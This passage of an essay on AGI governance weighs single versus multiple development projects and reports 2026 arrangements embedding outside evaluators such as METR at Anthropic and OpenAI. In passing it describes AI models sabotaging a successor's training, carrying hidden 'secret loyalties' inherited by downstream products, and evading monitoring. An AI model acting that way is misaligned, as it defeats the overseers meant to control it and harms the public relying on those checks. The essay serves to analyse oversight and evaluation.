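A small calculation, which is not in their exchange, shows where they differ. Let *p* be the chance that a project builds a safe AGI, and let *q* be the chance that things go well if one of two projects builds a safe AGI and the other a dangerous one. A single project succeeds with probability *p*. Two independent projects do better if

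*p*<sup>2</sup> + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q* > *p*, which simplifies to *q* > 1/2.

So adding a second project helps if the good AGI is more likely than not to beat the bad one, however safe or dangerous the projects are. The commenter thinks the good AGI would usually lose. Davidson thinks it would win in the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons capable of ending civilization.

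The number of projects matters more at the extremes, where one good project is enough to save everyone or one bad project is enough to ruin everything. With *p* at 40 percent, five projects would succeed 92 percent of the time in the first case and 1 percent of the time in the second. The calculation leaves out the possibility that racing lowers *p*, which would favour a single project, and that the owner of a safe AGI becomes a tyrant, which would favour several.

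### One trainer and many builders

One commenter proposed a compromise, which Davidson and Hadshar also mention in their note. A single central body would only pre-train the models and test them for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models to particular uses, build products and sell access. The companies would compete for customers without racing to train ever larger models, and the central body could not charge monopoly prices or use its profits for political lobbying.

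This would address most of the worries about access, but it would do less to prevent coups. The central body would still get each new model first. To test how dangerous models were, it would also need to turn them into AI researchers, so it would own systems that could help it pull further ahead. If it gave one of its models a secret loyalty, all the products built on that model might inherit that loyalty. The proposal explicitly leaves open whether the law could reliably limit this body's power.

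The boundary between training and adapting a model has also become less clear. Since 2024, developers have made models much more capable through the later stages of training, when a model practises difficult problems and learns from the results. The private companies could race on those stages instead if they controlled them, but would have much less to do if the central body did.

Davidson and Hadshar describe a reverse arrangement, in which several companies keep their own projects but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable AI. This would leave more independent centres of power. It would also be easier to introduce, because no one would have to merge companies. However, the central body would need to understand what was happening inside each company.

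### Inspectors inside the companies

In 2026 two of the leading companies began giving outside evaluators internal access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of finished models are not enough. A dangerous model might do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Testers who see only the model cannot judge those procedures. Apollo, which evaluates AI for several developers, points out that the behaviour behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose early in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it.

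In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and called on other companies to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, had started work. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see this material and publish their conclusions. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal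 AI Tools* (2026).

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI signed the agreements voluntarily, but finds that they fall short of Altman's promise. Each evaluator works on an agreed set of questions, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

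These events are some of the best evidence so far that rivals can push one another towards safety. One company made a commitment, and its main competitor publicly matched it and then carried out part of it. But both companies had also signed a White House accord that called for outside evaluators, so competition may not be the only cause. The commenter who applied the urn to AGI complained that companies had felt pressure to publish some kind of safety policy but that the policies were quite weak, and OpenAI's weaker version fits that complaint.

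Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a company. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a government that can punish the bank.

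The criticism that METR lacks authority is hard to answer. Evaluators can tell the public that a company is doing something dangerous, but they cannot stop a training run. Publicity has real power when customers, regulators and employees have time to react, but it would have much less in a takeoff that lasted weeks. Six people also cannot check everything that thousands of employees and far more AI agents do. They might find that nobody was monitoring an important system, but they could easily miss a carefully hidden loyalty.

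Evaluators would probably have more influence over several companies than over one merged project. If Anthropic expelled the evaluator METR while OpenAI let it stay, people would ask what Anthropic was hiding. A government that ran the only project could classify the evaluators' findings, and nobody could point to a competitor that published more. METR can also compare what it sees at two companies, which neither company can do for itself. But if both companies rely partly on METR, a danger it cannot recognize could go unnoticed at both.
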